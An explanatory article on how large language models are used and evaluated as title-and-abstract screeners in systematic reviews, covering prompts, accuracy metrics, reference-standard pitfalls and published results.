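# Reliability of large language models as screeners in systematic reviews

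## What is screening, and how does a language model do it?

A systematic review is a study that answers one question by gathering all the relevant research, following rules set in advance. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes how a medical team does this. The team writes a protocol, searches the relevant databases, checks every search result against fixed criteria, extracts data from the studies that qualify, assesses their quality and combines their results statistically. Most clinical guidelines are based on systematic reviews. Software engineers and environmental scientists write them too.

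Screening is the step in which people decide which search results meet a review's short written list of criteria. Cochrane, an international network of researchers that produces health reviews and sets standards for them, lists it in *Searching for studies* (2022) as the fifth of ten steps, after the search and before data collection. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* (Steijger, Thissen and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier review of how AI might improve the quality of life of people with dementia as a test case. To qualify for that review, a study had to involve people with at least suspected dementia, evaluate an AI-based approach to their daily living and report original empirical research. The reviewers excluded work on diagnosis or acute care, and anything not available in English or Dutch.

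### From the search to the included studies

Reviewers search broadly because a study that the search misses never gets screened. Each search result is a record, usually a title and an abstract with some bibliographic details. The same article often turns up in several databases, so software removes the duplicates before screening. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser-based screening tool that matches records by PubMed number. If that fails, it tries the DOI (a permanent identifier), and then the title, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

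People then screen in two passes. They first read the titles and abstracts and exclude studies that clearly do not qualify. Next, they read the full articles for the rest, including the methods and results, and keep the studies that qualify for the review. Under the standards in Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)*, they should give at least one explicit reason for excluding any study that a reader might have expected to find. For the first pass, they only need to report the number of exclusions.

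Most records that a search returns are excluded during screening. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 medical reviews whose searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records. The mean share of records included in the review was 2.94%, raised by a few high-yield reviews, and the median was 0.93%. The median number of full texts to read was 63. Field data cited by Kataoka and colleagues give a median of 2,928 records to screen, with 8% going on to full text and 1% into the review, or roughly 234 articles read and 29 included. The dementia review was similar, with 4,690 records, 283 full texts and 30 included studies.

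### Why two people screen, and which mistake costs more

Cochrane requires at least two people to decide independently which studies to include, with a process agreed beforehand for settling disagreements. A second person catches mistakes and reduces the effect of the first one's biases. Under the standard, a second person is desirable but not mandatory for screening titles and abstracts, and some teams save effort at this stage. In the dementia review, two people screened a tenth of the records and agreed on more than 80% of them, then one person screened the rest.

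A single screener takes about 60% less time than a pair, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022). The reduction is probably more than half because a pair also has to discuss its disagreements. In the trial that the paper cites, single screeners missed 13% of relevant studies, while pairs missed 3%.

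Screening can take months on the calendar but far fewer hours of work. Borah and colleagues found a mean of 67.3 weeks from a review's registration to its publication, and Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) write in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* that screening alone can take months. Yet the dementia team's software logged only 19 hours for 4,690 titles and abstracts, about 15 seconds each. These figures can be consistent because academics fit screening around other duties, and the 19 hours exclude a second screener's time, discussions and full-text reading. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) summarises an analysis of environmental reviews that found they took about 164 full-time person-days on average, with data extraction and quality appraisal taking as long as title-and-abstract screening or longer. Faster screening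 therefore shortens a review by less than calling screening a bottleneck suggests.

Wrongly rejecting a record is usually harder to correct than wrongly keeping one. If a screener keeps an irrelevant record, someone reads the full article and excludes it at the next stage. If a screener rejects a relevant record (a false exclusion), nobody has a reason to look at it again, and the review draws its conclusions from an incomplete set of studies. Sometimes the team finds the missing study another way. In one orthopaedic review that Affengruber and colleagues discuss, two-person screening had rejected 11 of 134 eligible publications because their titles and abstracts were uninformative, and the team recovered all 11 from the reference lists of the studies it had kept. Affengruber and colleagues rate this single case at high risk of bias, and only half of published rapid reviews (reviews done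 in a hurry, often with one screener) check reference lists.

It is less clear whether missing a study changes a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites two earlier investigations of single screening. In one, the missed studies substantially changed the conclusions in 3 of 6 screenings, and in the other they had no effect. Because the evidence is thin, teams keep doubtful records at the first pass, but this adds work. In a set of 2,928 records with 1% relevant, a screener who wrongly keeps one irrelevant record in ten sends about 290 irrelevant articles to full-text reading, about ten for every relevant study.

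### Tools that learn from a reviewer's labels

Software has helped with screening for years, mostly by changing the order in which people read the records. *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020) presents ASReview, a free, open-source tool, as a remedy for imbalanced data, where only a fraction of the records is relevant and reading them in arbitrary order wastes most of the effort.

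de Bruin, Lombaers and colleagues (2025), in *ASReview LAB v.2*, set out the cycle. A reviewer first labels some records, at least one relevant and one irrelevant. The program turns every title and abstract into numbers, in the default version by weighting its words and word pairs, and fits a classifier, a statistical rule that separates the relevant labels from the irrelevant ones. It then sorts the unread records by predicted relevance and shows the reviewer the top one. Each new label feeds back into the classifier, which reorders the queue, and so on until the team stops.

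The program isn't given the review's criteria and relies only on the labels a person assigns to records. A person still makes every screening judgment, but the program's ranking determines which records fall below the stopping point and go unread. The risk is that some of these are relevant. Steijger and colleagues reran the dementia review in ASReview 1.3 and stopped once they had screened at least 10% of the records and then met 50 irrelevant ones in a row. With the default settings, they read 830 records in 4.3 hours and found 16 of the 30 included studies. With a more elaborate configuration, they found 21 after 798 records. They acknowledge that a stricter rule, such as 100 irrelevant records in a row, might have caught more.

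A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can screen records using the same written criteria that a human screener would get. It learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, and these let it respond to instructions in ordinary language. Guo, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Paper Screening for Clinical Reviews Using Large Language Models*, count it as an advantage that the method needs no labelled records to start.

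A second difference is that earlier decisions have no effect on later ones if each record goes to the model separately. Hilkenmeier and colleagues think this makes screening more consistent, because people tend to shift their reading of the criteria as they work through the records. The drawback is that a badly worded criterion goes out with every request and can cause the same error thousands of times until somebody rewrites it, whereas a ranking tool adjusts as the reviewer labels records. De Bruin and colleagues argue that people must remain the final judges and that the models should serve as a check, because language models can produce false output.

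### One record's path through a request

The text given to a model is called the prompt. Guo and colleagues print their short prompt in full. It instructs the model to act as a researcher screening papers for a review, and to exclude an article that meets any exclusion criterion or fails any inclusion criterion and include it otherwise. The model must answer with one word. The record's text and the two lists of criteria follow, and the prompt ends with "Decision:", which the model completes.

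This is a zero-shot prompt, meaning it contains no example records labeled with the correct decision. A few-shot prompt includes such examples but can otherwise be nearly identical. In the templates in *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025), the zero-shot version asks for a decision based on the criteria, and the few-shot version asks for one based on "criteria and examples".

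Anyone can paste such a prompt into a chat interface, a web page or app for typing prompts and reading replies, but this becomes unworkable with thousands of records. Screening studies mostly use the programming interface (API), through which a program sends the prompt and receives the reply. The script that Guo's team wrote loops through the rows of a spreadsheet. For each row, it sends the instructions, title, abstract and criteria together and writes the answer in a column named "decision". In work published in January 2024, screening one set of 14,771 records through the ChatGPT and GPT-4 interfaces took just under 11 hours and cost about $25. Programs can also send many requests at once. In *AISysRev*, Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2025) report speeds of 100 to 300 papers a minute, depending on the model and its host, compared with about four a minute for the dementia reviewers.

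Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one, and they count both the prompt and the reply. Some models also generate intermediate "reasoning" tokens before they answer, which are billed as output. Screening one title and abstract costs little. *SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025) ran nine models on 24 software engineering reviews, and even the most expensive model cost less than $40 per review. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle at once. A single abstract is far below the limit in current models, but full articles and requests that carry many records use far more tokens.

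Another setting, the temperature, controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each token. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so repeated requests usually produce the same answer, though this isn't guaranteed. The SESR-Eval team set the temperature to zero. Kataoka and colleagues validated their tool with Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview at 1.0, but the tool defaults to a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at zero.

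One example published by Guo and colleagues is a pilot trial of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, in patients with mild COVID-19. The model answered "included", which matched the human decision. In a separate request, the team showed the model its own decision and the human one, and asked for an explanation. The model replied that the trial compared ivermectin with standard care in adult patients and reported viral clearance and adverse events. An explanation produced this way doesn't show how the model reached its first answer. For another study in the same set, the model had answered "excluded" but then explained that the article met every inclusion criterion and should be included.

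Later prompts usually request the decision and the reason together, in a format that a program can parse. The prompt in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) requires a decision to include or exclude, a confidence level of high, medium or low, and one or two sentences of explanation. Its sample entry for the criteria contains only the name of a drug class and a count of records and inclusions, much less than a human screener would want. In SESR-Eval, the model replies in JSON, a text format with named fields, and gives a yes-or-no answer, a probability and a rating from 1 to 7 for the record as a whole and for each criterion. The plugin that Kataoka and colleagues built requests a probability between 0 and 1, a list of reasons, and the passages of the abstract that support them, and stores everything in a shared spreadsheet. The review team then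 uses a slider to set the probability below which records are excluded, and can see how many records each setting would exclude. For full texts, the plugin sends the PDF itself and requests two to five verbatim quotations with page numbers.

Abstracts are hard to screen when they leave out information needed to apply the criteria. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) gives an example from a review of expert judgment in estimating software effort. One paper was about effort estimation, but neither its title nor its abstract mentioned expert judgment. The human screeners kept it to avoid losing a possibly relevant study, but the model excluded it. A prompt like the one from 2024 can lead to this because the model has only two answers to choose from and can easily treat a criterion the abstract doesn't mention as unmet. Kataoka's team tells the model to include a record when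 in doubt. The screening instructions in *ReviewPilot* (2026) add the answer "uncertain" for records whose title and abstract leave the decision open, and reserve "probably exclude" and "definitely exclude" for records whose content indicates that they don't meet the criteria.

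## How is a screener's accuracy measured, and against what?

An evaluator scores a screener by comparing its decisions with a reference standard, a set of decisions that count as correct. A relevant record is a true positive (TP) if the screener keeps it and a false negative (FN), or false exclusion, if the screener rejects it. An irrelevant record is a true negative (TN) if rejected and a false positive (FP) if kept. Evaluators calculate all the usual measures from these four counts, which together form a table called a confusion matrix.

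If a search returns 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant, the prevalence is 2%. A model with 95% sensitivity keeps 190 of the 200 relevant records and misses 10. If its specificity is 90%, it rejects 8,820 of the 9,800 irrelevant records and keeps 980. People then have 1,170 records left to read, about one in six of them relevant. The table compares this model with a baseline that rejects every record unread. N is the total number of records.

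| Measure | Formula | Model | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 16.2% | undefined |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 90.1% | 98% |
| Workload reduction | (TN + FN) / N | 88.3% | 100% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.28 | 0 |
| F2 | 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP) | 0.48 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.37 | undefined |
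| Kappa | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) | 0.25 | 0 |
| AC1 | same form, different Pe | 0.89 | 0.98 |

When few records are relevant, accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can rank a screener that finds none of them above one that finds many. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a test of 18 models on three biomedical reviews. On one review, Gemma 7B rejected all 4,496 records it classified, including 172 relevant ones, and scored 96.2% accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of the 172 but scored 91.8%.

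Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of records that are relevant. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model in the example would reach 51% precision if 1,000 of the 10,000 records were relevant, and 9% if only 100 were. A precision figure from one review therefore doesn't apply to a review with a different prevalence.

F1 and F2 each combine precision and sensitivity into one number. F1 treats them as equally important, while F2 treats sensitivity as twice as important as precision. Neither uses the true negatives, so neither counts the 8,820 irrelevant records that nobody has to read.

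The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts. It is the ordinary correlation between the screener's decisions and the reference standard, and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. It treats a missed study and a needlessly kept record as equally bad, though review teams rarely do. Madeyski and colleagues therefore propose a weighted version (WMCC) that counts each relevant record several times. The default is ten, a choice for which they admit they have no independent rationale. With this default, the WMCC is the MCC that the same screener would get if relevant records were ten times as common. In the example, the WMCC is 0.74.

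Kappa and AC1 measure agreement beyond chance. Both use the observed agreement, Po (here 0.901), and the agreement expected by chance, Pe, but they estimate Pe differently. For kappa, Pe = kr + (1 − k)(1 − r), where k is the share of records that the model keeps (0.117) and r is the share that the reference standard keeps (0.02). This gives 0.868, which leaves little room for the model to do better than chance. AC1 uses the average of the two shares, q = 0.0685, and sets Pe = 2q(1 − q) = 0.128. This makes AC1 steadier than kappa when one answer is rare, and useful for comparing two runs of a model. But it fails as a measure of accuracy in the same way as the raw percentage, because a model that rejects every record scores 0.98. Madeyski and colleagues also object to reporting kappa next to sensitivity for the same data, because kappa treats both sets of decisions as fallible, while sensitivity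 takes one of them as the truth.

Workload reduction depends on what a team counts as work. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, tested GPT-4o on a continually updated review of drugs that act on dopamine. They assumed that people would still screen every record without an abstract. For the original search, they also deducted 1,045 records that people had screened to provide material for developing the prompts. The workload reduction was 66% for that search and 79% and 86% for two later updates. None of these figures includes the time spent developing and testing the prompts, which lasted from July to September 2024.

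### What published evaluations report

Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 papers that test language models as screeners. Of these, 22 reported standard sensitivity, 17 reported accuracy, and only three reported the Matthews correlation. Seven published complete confusion matrices, and four more gave enough detail to reconstruct them. Without the counts of true and false positives and negatives, readers can't calculate measures missing from a paper. Five papers claimed workload savings, but none weighed those savings against the harm of missing studies.

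The team drew a convenience sample from two earlier reviews and its own searches, and one person extracted the data. The papers are mostly from 2023 and 2024. The team's reanalysis of the SESR-Eval results on software engineering reviews shows the effect of choosing a poor measure more clearly. One of those reviews had 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant. The workload reductions below are calculated from the published counts.

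| Model | Relevant records missed | Irrelevant records kept | Accuracy | MCC | WMCC | Workload reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 (63.3%) | 213 | 94.4% | 0.387 | 0.466 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 (43.9%) | 331 | 94.3% | 0.481 | 0.604 | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 30 (5.8%) | 1,743 | 81.7% | 0.401 | 0.724 | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 (1.9%) | 7,598 | 21.5% | 0.093 | 0.228 | 16.4% |

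Choosing the model with the best accuracy would lose almost two thirds of the evidence, and choosing by MCC would lose 44%. Choosing by sensitivity alone would leave 84% of the records still to read. GPT-4o, probably the model a review team would want, ranks first only on weighted MCC. MCC and weighted MCC ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 reviews where a comparison was possible. In all 12, the top model changed at a weight below seven, so the difference doesn't depend on setting the weight at ten.

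The weighted score is easier to use for ranking than to interpret. It is higher than plain MCC in every row of this table, although Madeyski and colleagues tell readers to expect it to be lower because of the added penalty for misses. Giving relevant records more weight also makes them less rare in the calculation, which raises the score. The raw counts of relevant records missed and irrelevant records kept are easier to understand.

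Evaluators also have to decide how to count records when they can't read the model's answer as a decision. The 18-model test left these records out of its counts. In a real review, a person would check them, so Madeyski and colleagues recommend counting them as kept.

### How often people make mistakes

The reference standard usually comes from human screeners. In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) measured how often such screeners' decisions are wrong. They analysed 25 reviews, covering 139,467 records, that one US centre carried out between 2010 and 2017. Two people independently screened each abstract, and the article went to full-text reading if either voted to include it. The team counted a decision as an error if it disagreed with the final list of included studies. The error rate was 10.76% (95% confidence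 interval 7.43% to 14.09%), and averages for clinical areas ranged from about 6% to 21%.

This error rate counts both wrong rejections and votes to keep records that full-text reading later ruled out, so it doesn't measure the share of relevant studies that people miss. A wrong rejection could be detected only if the other reviewer kept the record and the study reached the final list. Since 5.48% of records reached that list and each had two reviewers, wrong rejections can make up at most 2.74% of all decisions, or about a quarter of the errors. The rest were votes to keep, many of them sensibly cautious. By the same measure, a screener who rejected everything would have an error rate of 5.48%, about half that of the trained reviewers. Wang and colleagues also point out that their data leave out any record that both reviewers wrongly rejected, because it went no further in the process.

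*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020), the trial that Affengruber and colleagues cite, measured the sensitivity of single and paired screening directly. The researchers recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for volunteers. After a training exercise, each participant was randomly assigned 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. They made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. Single screening had a sensitivity of 86.6% (80.6% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 79.2%. For pairs, sensitivity rose to 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%) and specificity fell to 68.7%. If two people's mistakes were unrelated, a pair would have missed about 1.8% of relevant studies instead of 2.5%, so people tend to make mistakes on the same abstracts.

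Experience seems to matter a great deal, though few people have been tested. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, collected 23 single screenings by nine reviewers. The median share of studies missed was 5%, ranging from 0 to 58%. It was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience. One of those three missed 11 of 19 studies in one review, and did all three screenings in which the missing studies substantially changed the findings. Most of these evaluations used the result of double screening as the reference standard, so a study that both people overlooked didn't count as missed.

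Other measurements vary just as widely. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* cites three earlier studies, some with student reviewers, in which individual reviewers' sensitivity ranged from 47% to 90%, while pairs of reviewers missed 0 to 1% of eligible studies. In a 2026 living review, *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, Cochrane Crowd volunteers found 109 of 123 eligible studies, or 89%. The review attributes the missed studies partly to a training module with only five practice records.

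Pairs of human screeners can also miss many relevant records. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint about a workflow called otto-SR, graduate-level researchers reached only 81.7% sensitivity on five reviews with 32,357 records. A 2026 conference abstract of the same title by Cao attributes this result to a dual human workflow. Their specificity was 98.1%, far above the 68.7% of the pairs in Gartlehner's trial, so they were much stricter about what they kept. Human screeners, like models, can miss fewer relevant records by keeping more irrelevant ones to read. Whether a model "beats humans" therefore depends on which humans it is compared with and how cautious they were told to be.

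### Abstract-stage decisions or final inclusions

A published review provides two reference standards, the records that people kept after reading the abstracts and the studies that they included after reading the full texts. The same model decisions can score very differently against the two. In the second update of the dopamine review, people kept 12 records at the abstract stage and eventually included two. GPT-4o kept seven of the 12, including both of the final studies. Its sensitivity was therefore 58% against the abstract-stage decisions and 100% against the final inclusions. For the original search, the two figures were 91% and 100%.

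When a model rejects a record that people kept only because they were in doubt, its decision often matches the one they would reach after reading the full article. Madeyski and colleagues cite a 2024 test of ChatGPT-4 on two software engineering reviews. Judged against people's decisions at the abstract stage, the model wrongly rejected 16 and 35 records, but only two and four of these, respectively, were still included after full-text screening.

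Sensitivity for included studies isn't always higher than sensitivity for all relevant records, however. In the earlier example, the model missed 10 of the 200 relevant records, so its sensitivity was 95%. Suppose 40 of the 200 end up in the review. If all 10 missed records were doubtful ones that people later excluded, the model's sensitivity for included studies is 100%. If all 10 were among the 40, it is 75%.

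Final inclusions are the better standard for judging whether a review would have lost evidence. However, they are a slightly unfair test of any screener, because people chose them using the full articles and the screener saw only the abstracts. There are also far fewer of them, which makes the sensitivity estimate less certain. An evaluation that reports sensitivity without identifying the standard used is hard to compare with any other.

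### Records that nobody checked

Under both standards, a record's relevance is confirmed only if somebody advances it to full-text reading. All other records count as irrelevant by default, a problem known as partial verification. If both human screeners wrongly reject a relevant record, the evaluation counts it as a false positive when the model keeps it and as a correct exclusion when the model rejects it too.

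In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) compared people and models on 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze, but determined eligibility for only 859. Another 209 were not advanced by any screening procedure that fed into the review, and the team couldn't obtain the full text of the remaining 63. Of the 859, 316 were eligible. The team calls its results "operational recall" because they cover only the eligible records it could confirm. If one in twenty of the 209 had been eligible, the recall of a procedure that found 260 of the 316 would drop from 82% to 80%. Before the comparison, one person had also removed 4,160 records by title alone, and nobody measured how many of those were relevant.

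The gap widens when a model decides which records people look at. *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for literature reviews, started with 2,000 hand-labelled records, 52 of them relevant. It used this set to choose a group of models that missed no relevant records in the evaluation portion, then ran them on 40,981 unlabelled records. People checked only the 4,165 records that the models kept, and confirmed 1,767 as relevant. The other 36,816 were labelled negative without a human check. A later relabelling of a random subset found two false negatives. Testing a new model on these labels therefore partly measures how well it agrees with the models used to create them.

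There is some evidence that reviews overlook eligible studies. In the otto-SR preprint, the workflow found 114 eligible studies for 12 Cochrane reviews that had included 64 in total, and two people checked every discrepancy. The workflow updated the reviews as well as repeating them, so the extra 50 may include studies that weren't available when the original reviews were done.

### Labels changed after a model objects

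Some evaluators try to correct the reference standard by rechecking records where a model disagrees with it. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested how many records fit in one request, using 790 records from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after a heart attack. They flagged a label if Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 contradicted it in all ten runs. Two reviewers, who could see the models' decisions, then settled the flagged labels. They changed five, all from "include" to "exclude", which left 93 relevant records.

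The new labels may well be right. Fagerberg and colleagues explain that the Cochrane authors had listed every publication connected with an included trial, including ones they didn't use in their analysis. But the new labels also raise the highest possible score for a model that rejected all five from 93 out of 98 (95%) to 100%. The procedure can raise a model's score but can't lower it, because mistakes that the model shares with the human screeners are never reviewed.

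Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, used the same method on a larger scale. Three experts labelled 5,263 records on how researchers establish causes of death, with one expert per record. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then screened the whole set, and the experts rechecked the roughly 40% where it disagreed with them. The team tested this check on 14 known labelling errors. The model flagged 11 but agreed with the wrong label on the other three, and errors of that kind stay in the reference standard. The team then used the labels to train and test a smaller model from the same family, which may make some of the same mistakes as the larger one.

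When a model disagrees with a human label, the label usually isn't wrong. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* examined 108 disagreements across six software engineering reviews and attributed five to human error. The researchers were judging disagreements with their own decisions, so the true number could be higher. A fairer check would have people reread a random sample of records, including some where the model and the label agree, without seeing either decision.

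### Reviews that a model may have read

Most evaluations use finished reviews because the decisions about which studies to include are already known. This creates a risk of data contamination, meaning that the test material was in the model's training data. A model trained on the published review, which lists the included studies, may partly recall the answer instead of working it out from the criteria. Training on the abstracts alone doesn't matter much.

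Fagerberg and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination, because their source review first appeared online in 2024, after several earlier versions, and Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for both Gemini models they tested. They argue that contamination matters less for their main question, how performance changes with batch size, because they compare each model with itself. This is reasonable, but contamination could still have inflated the absolute sensitivities. Of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined, only one reported testing an existing model on finished reviews published after that model's release. Nine others avoided most of the problem by screening for a new review.

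People who write the prompt can also leak test answers into it. If a team rewords its prompt until the model gets the test records right, the final score partly reflects that tuning. Teams can prevent this by setting the test records aside before they start work on the prompt. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), looked for this safeguard in 229 studies covering 440 tasks, including screening and data extraction, and found no report of it in 99.8% of the tasks. Some teams may have set records aside without reporting it, but readers can't tell.

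### Many runs, few relevant records

At 100 records per request, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sensitivity of 1.00 in the stem cell test, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00. Fagerberg and colleagues calculated this interval from ten runs over the same records, so it shows how much the model's average sensitivity would vary if they repeated the test on those records. It doesn't reflect the uncertainty from having only 93 relevant records, because all ten runs used the same ones.

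To see how much 93 records can prove, suppose that the model missed none of them and that its true sensitivity on records of this kind is s. If the records are independent, the chance of keeping all 93 is s multiplied by itself 93 times, or s⁹³. The lower end of a standard 95% interval is the value of s at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

s⁹³ = 0.025, so s = 0.025^(1/93) ≈ 0.961

A perfect score on 93 records is therefore compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 96%, or one missed study in 26. A one-sided bound, which allows a 5% chance of error instead of 2.5%, gives 96.8%. The "rule of three" is a quick approximation of the one-sided bound. After no misses in n records, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3/n.

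Even the 96% bound is somewhat too high, because the 93 records come from only 53 trials, and a model that correctly includes one report of a trial will probably include another. If the records carry only as much information as 53 independent ones, the bound falls to 93%.

Many perfect sensitivity scores come from small numbers of relevant studies, so the true sensitivity could be lower. In the dopamine review, GPT-4o identified all 60 included studies from the original search, which gives a lower confidence bound of 94%. It also scored 100% in the updates, but with only one and two included studies, the lower bounds were 2.5% and 16%. The models that labelled *SciLitBench* had shown perfect sensitivity on at most 52 relevant records, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of 93%. At that rate, the benchmark would be missing about 130 relevant records, in addition to the 1,767 that people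 confirmed.

Madeyski and colleagues reject intervals of this kind for two reasons. They argue that if a model has screened every record in a finished review, its score is a complete count for that review and has no sampling error. They also distrust formulas that treat abstracts as independent. The first point holds for that one review, but most readers want to know how the model will do on the next one. The second is correct, but because related records carry less information than independent ones, the true uncertainty is usually larger than those formulas give.

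One suggestion for a team that tests a model on a sample of its own records is to draw many smaller subsets from the sample and see how the score varies. This fails when the model missed nothing in the sample, which is when caution matters most. The model then missed nothing in any subset either, so the method returns an interval from 100% to 100%.

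## How accurate are models on titles and abstracts?

In tests, language models usually keep between 75% and 100% of the relevant records in medical reviews, but more often between 30% and 65% in software engineering reviews. Results vary more between reviews than between models. Models that miss few relevant records tend to keep many irrelevant ones.

### The tests of 2023 and 2024

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) summarises much of the early work. In a 2023 test by Tran and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo screened 22,666 records from five reviews by Cochrane researchers. It kept 97.1% of the relevant records but excluded only 37.7% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-4 was much stricter when Guo and colleagues tested it on more than 24,000 records from six clinical reviews, in a study published in January 2024. It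 excluded 91% of the irrelevant records but kept only 76% of the relevant ones.

The same model can also be lenient on one review and strict on another. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of large language models in abstract screening*, Li, Sun and Tan (2024) compared several models on small sets of records. The table shows the results for four of the models on two of the sets.

| Model | Set 1: sensitivity | Set 1: specificity | Set 2: sensitivity | Set 2: specificity |
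|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 81.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 96.9% | 47.0% | 31.5% | 100% |
| Google PaLM 2 | 64.7% | 95.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Meta Llama 2 | 100% | 52.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |

For most models, the percentages are based on 32 relevant records in the first set and 73 in the second, with 100 irrelevant records in each. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 missed about 3% of relevant records in the first set and 69% in the second, so a team that had tested it only on the first set would have greatly underestimated how many it would miss in the second.

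### Six models on 23 Cochrane reviews

Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested models on a much larger scale and had people screen some of the same records. They took all 23 reviews from one 2023 issue of Cochrane's database and reran the published searches. The reviews ranged from one on blue-light filtering spectacles, with 195 records, to one on the uptake of treatment recommendations in acute stroke care, with 20,319. After the team removed 8,604 records without abstracts, 119,695 remained. A record counted as relevant if the Cochrane authors had included the study in their review, as they had for 271 records.

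Running every combination of model and prompt on the full set would have cost too much, so the team also built a smaller set of 800 records. It contained the 271 relevant records, plus 23 irrelevant ones from each review. Six models screened this set with six prompts, most of which differed in how strongly they encouraged the model to include a record. Three researchers independently screened the same 800 abstracts. The team then chose one prompt per model and ran five of the models on the full set, leaving out GPT-4 because GPT-4o was better and cheaper. If a model repeatedly gave no usable answer, the team counted the record as kept.

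| Screener | Sensitivity (800) | Specificity (800) | Precision (800) | Sensitivity (119,695) | Specificity (119,695) | Precision (119,695) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 74.5% | 96.2% | 91.0% | – | – | – |
| Researcher B | 72.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% | – | – | – |
| Researcher C | 77.5% | 95.5% | 89.7% | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 100% | 41.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.5% | 97.5% | 92.7% | – | – | – |
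| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 89.6% | 81.8% | 90.4% | 94.9% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.0% | 94.3% | 87.3% | 75.6% | 97.6% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.1% | 67.5% | 57.8% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.9% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 82.3% | 98.2% | 9.6% |

On the 800 records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher sensitivity and specificity than all three researchers. It kept 222 relevant records, compared with 210 for the best researcher. GPT-4o kept 247 but also kept about 55 irrelevant records, compared with 19 to 24 for each researcher. The comparison favours the models somewhat because the team chose the prompts based on their scores on these same records. The researchers also screened for 23 unrelated topics and were measured against Cochrane authors who knew their subject and had read the full articles.

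Sensitivity barely changed on the full set, where it ranged from 75.6% to 100%. The relevant records were the same 271, so only variation between runs could change how many of them a model kept. The larger test therefore adds almost no evidence about sensitivity. The team chose GPT-3.5's prompt because it had missed none of these records, so that model's perfect score needs particular caution.

### Why precision is so low in a real search

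The full set did change the number of irrelevant records. The small set had about two for each relevant record, and the full set had 441. Precision depends on this ratio and on how well the model separates the two groups:

precision / (1 − precision) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

The left side is the number of relevant records per irrelevant one among those the model keeps. The first term on the right is the same ratio in the search results, and the second is the factor by which the model improves it. On the full set, GPT-4o kept 90.4% of the relevant records and 5.1% of the irrelevant ones, about an 18-fold improvement. The search results had one relevant record per 441 irrelevant ones, so the records it kept had about one per 25, a precision just under 4%. On the small set, only a ninefold improvement was enough for a precision of 82%.

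GPT-4o was therefore better at rejecting irrelevant records in the full set, even though its precision fell by a factor of more than 20. Specificity rose for all five models. A likely reason is that the largest searches make up most of the full set and return many plainly off-topic records, while the small set gave every review equal weight.

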